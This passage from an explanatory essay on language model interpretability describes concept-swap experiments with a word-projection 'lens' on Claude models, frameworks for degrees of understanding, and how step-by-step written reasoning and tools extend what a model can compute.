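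Here h is the vector at the chosen layer and W is the network's usual final step, which converts a vector into scores for words. A high score for a word means the vector tends to make the model say it, now or later. The method also gives a direction for each word, so researchers can replace one concept with another.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

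The direction for "spider" might have contained some of the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers compared swaps of intermediate concepts with swaps of final answers at different layers. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier, as we would expect if the model uses the animal to find the number.

Repeating the intermediate swap on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of cases in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. This test covers many more facts than the Dallas experiment, and is evidence that the result generalises across inputs. The failures may come from questions that the models answer in another way, or from the lens missing part of the concept.

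The best evidence for a shared format comes from making the same change in different tasks. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, main language and continent, and each answer changed to the correct one for China. They then tried 192 such swaps across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 cases, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

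The swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers. They tended to fail when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, so the model may represent small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture. The results support a common format for some kinds of information, but they don't show that all the information in the model is equally available to every process.

The lens might simply pick out directions with broad effects on output, in which case their influence on reasoning would be unsurprising. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each representation into the part that the lens directions could describe and the rest. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed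 the answer as expected on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest worked on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when they kept the lens part fixed.

Many tasks don't seem to need this format. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question that followed. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model can evidently keep writing in a language without relying on the representation it uses to answer questions about that language.

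The same division appeared when researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did much worse at multi-step questions, analogies and translation, scoring well below an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Flexible use of a concept therefore seems to depend on the shared format much more than routine processing does.

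These findings are compatible with piecemeal planning, because a model can hold a plan in a common format and still have to learn separately how to use it in a poem, a sentence or a program. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned word "fight" with "light" before the end of the second line, the model wrote "morning light". The planned word was in the same format as "spider" and "France", and changing it also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning". However, the researchers applied the swap at every position, so it may also have made the whole line more about light.

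A model that relies on heuristics could also use a shared format. If a process takes "China" as input and produces "Beijing", it may be using a general method for finding capitals or a large collection of stored facts.

### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to describe mixtures of mechanisms. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the model connects. Their later work treats the Dallas prompt as a case of several mechanisms at once.

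In conceptual understanding, the model connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model was active on descriptions in several languages and on pictures of the bridge. In state-of-the-world understanding, the model connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can also track changes. In principled understanding, it replaces many separate facts with a compact rule that explains them.

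Haiku's antonym features are a good example of conceptual understanding because they connect the same idea across three languages. The exact methods that small networks learn for modular addition are the best candidates for principled understanding. Llama's arithmetic is harder to classify because the model has concepts for numbers and some organised structure, but the evidence for a compact rule is incomplete.

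Beckmann and Queloz credit OthelloGPT with state-of-the-world understanding because it tracks the board. It does so using local heuristics, but this doesn't undermine their claim, because a collection of separate rules can maintain a representation that the rest of the network uses systematically.

Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game. They suggested that simpler heuristics may be enough once few empty squares remain. If so, a model that has a better mechanism won't necessarily use it when a simpler one works.

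For this reason, Beckmann and Queloz think it is more useful to ask which mechanism handles a particular task than to assign language models as a class to one level of understanding. This is a sensible approach to the evidence here, but their categories can't settle borderline cases because they don't specify how compact a set of rules must be to count as a principle. Deciding when heuristics amount to an algorithm is much the same problem.

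### What changes when a model can write out its steps

Even a very general mechanism has to fit into a limited number of layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and used the lens to track its intermediate results. The first, 21, ranked first in the lens's output about 71 per cent of the way through the network, followed by 42 and then the answer, 49. Each result depended on the one before, so a much longer calculation would run out of layers.

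Written working eases this limit, because no single forward pass has to do the whole calculation. To add 4,726 and 3,859, for example, the model can write the following steps:

1. 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
2. 2 + 5 + 1 = 8.
3. 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
4. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which gives 8,585.

Each step requires only adding small numbers, and a feature like Haiku's for 6 and 9 would be enough for much of the first step. The whole procedure is an algorithm that works on numbers of any length, even if the model uses heuristics or memorised sums for each step.

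Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for this difference using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Removing the lens directions hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance considerably less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered the same problems directly. They think writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them internally. Written reasoning also let models combine pairs of invented facts that they couldn't combine in a single pass.

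Tools can reduce the model's work further. A model that can run code only has to write the right expression, and the computer does the arithmetic exactly. Even a model that often gets three-digit multiplication wrong in one pass could reliably multiply hundred-digit numbers this way, if it copied them correctly.

The internal mechanisms still affect how often step-by-step working succeeds. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 82 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will do so about 98 per cent of the time. Checking the result can catch some errors, but the model also has to choose suitable steps, and it can't use a calculator to find out that it has set up the wrong problem.
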